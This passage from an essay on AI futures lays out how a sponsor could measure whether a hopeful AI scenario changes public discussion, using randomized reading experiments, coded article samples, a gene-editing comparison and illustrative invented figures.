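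None of these experiments gave people a hopeful story about AI, the kind that FLI, Foresight and XPRIZE paid for. A sponsor could test such a story for much less than the price of a film. Participants would be randomly assigned to read a hopeful AI story, an alarming one or an unrelated one of the same length. They would list the AI futures they consider possible, and give each a probability, before reading, straight afterwards and a month later. The lists would show whether a story widened their range, and the probabilities would show whether it merely made them more optimistic.

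Such a test needs a fairly large sample. If estimates of risk typically vary by 30 percentage points from person to person, each group needs about 565 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference. An experiment with 50 people in each group would probably miss it, and the sponsor might wrongly conclude that stories don't work.

### A measurement plan

In January 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* credited Kokotajlo with having "helped spark a global conversation". He may have done so, but the article doesn't measure it. Gallup's poll on the country's biggest problems wouldn't measure it either. The AI Futures Project predicted that only 4 per cent of Americans would name AI in that poll in 2027, and noted that climate change had recently scored 1 per cent. Such a poll can show that people are more worried, but not which futures they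 have in mind.

Counting what people write is more direct, and researchers have long counted expressions of hope and fear. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes earlier work which found that interest in AI grew after 2009 and that coverage was generally more positive than negative. FLI's complaint about dystopias could still be right if journalists praise new products but write gloomily about the distant future. A sponsor should do this counting before deciding what is missing.

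The plan below shows how to find out whether discussion changed, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that on 1 March a sponsor releases a scenario in which anyone can use powerful AI and the safeguards work.

1. Before the release, publish the measure: the share of articles about AI's future that describe this combination.
2. Choose a fixed list of newspapers, policy journals and blogs. Draw 400 articles at random from the six months before the release and 400 from the six months after.
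3. Remove the dates, shuffle the articles and ask two people to code each one on the six coding questions.
4. Do the same for a subject that the release did not touch, such as the future of gene editing.

| Subject | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 24 of 400 (6%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | +6 points |
| Gene editing | 20 of 400 (5%) | 32 of 400 (8%) | +3 points |

The share for AI doubled, but the scenario's release may account for only part of the increase. Writers also became more hopeful about widely available gene editing, which the scenario can't explain. Perhaps they had grown more interested in open technology generally. Subtracting the gene-editing increase from the AI increase leaves three percentage points that might be due to the release.

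Even those three points could be due to chance. With 400 articles in each group, the margin of error is about five points, so the true effect could be anything from a two-point fall to an eight-point rise. Cutting the margin to two points would take about 2,800 articles per group, or 11,200 in all. If two people each spent five minutes on every article, the coding would take almost 1,900 hours. A language model could do most of it if people checked a good sample. Hou and colleagues used a model to count human-like descriptions of AI, then validated its work by hand.

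Some of the later articles will be about the scenario itself, so the sponsor should repeat the count without them. If 12 of the 48 are reviews or reports of its launch, that leaves 36 of 388 articles, or about 9 per cent. The rise would then be only three points, the same as for gene editing. People would have discussed the scenario, but there would be no sign that they had taken up the idea elsewhere.

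An unrelated event can produce the same totals as a successful release. Suppose that on 1 May volunteers use a free AI model to stop a large cyberattack. Journalists who have never heard of the scenario then write about open AI models that protect people. The table shows the share of AI articles that describe the combination in two imaginary cases.

| Period | The release caused the rise | The cyberattack caused the rise |
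|---|---|---|
| September to October | 6% | 6% |
| November to December | 6% | 6% |
| January to February | 6% | 6% |
| March to April, after the release | 14% | 6% |
| May to June, after the cyberattack | 12% | 16% |
| July to August | 10% | 14% |

In both cases the average rises from 6 to 12 per cent. Gene editing doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because the cyberattack would not affect it either. Only the timing differs, so a sponsor should keep the monthly figures instead of reporting a single average. If the attack had happened in the same week as the release, the researcher would have to look for details that appear only in the scenario.

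The sponsor also needs a measure of overall range. One simple measure is the chance that two articles picked at random give different answers to a coding question. Suppose companies control AI in 70 per cent of articles published before the release, governments in 24 per cent and anyone who wants it in 6 per cent. The chance is 1 − (0.70² + 0.24² + 0.06²), or about 45 per cent. If the shares after the release are 66, 22 and 12 per cent, it rises to about 50 per cent.

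The same measure can reveal when a story that is widely read and used has narrowed discussion. For example, a gripping story about one company might attract a million visitors and many imitators, and move the shares to 80, 15 and 5 per cent. The chance that two articles differ would then fall to about a third.

A sponsor who can control who hears about a scenario first can better separate its effect from that of other events. The sponsor could list 400 journalists who cover technology, choose 200 at random and brief only them. If 36 of the briefed journalists and 18 of the others had written about the neglected future six months later, the difference would be nine percentage points, with a margin of error of just under seven. A cyberattack could not easily explain the gap, because both groups would hear about it. But journalists read one another, and if the briefed ones influenced the rest,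 the comparison would understate the briefing's effect.
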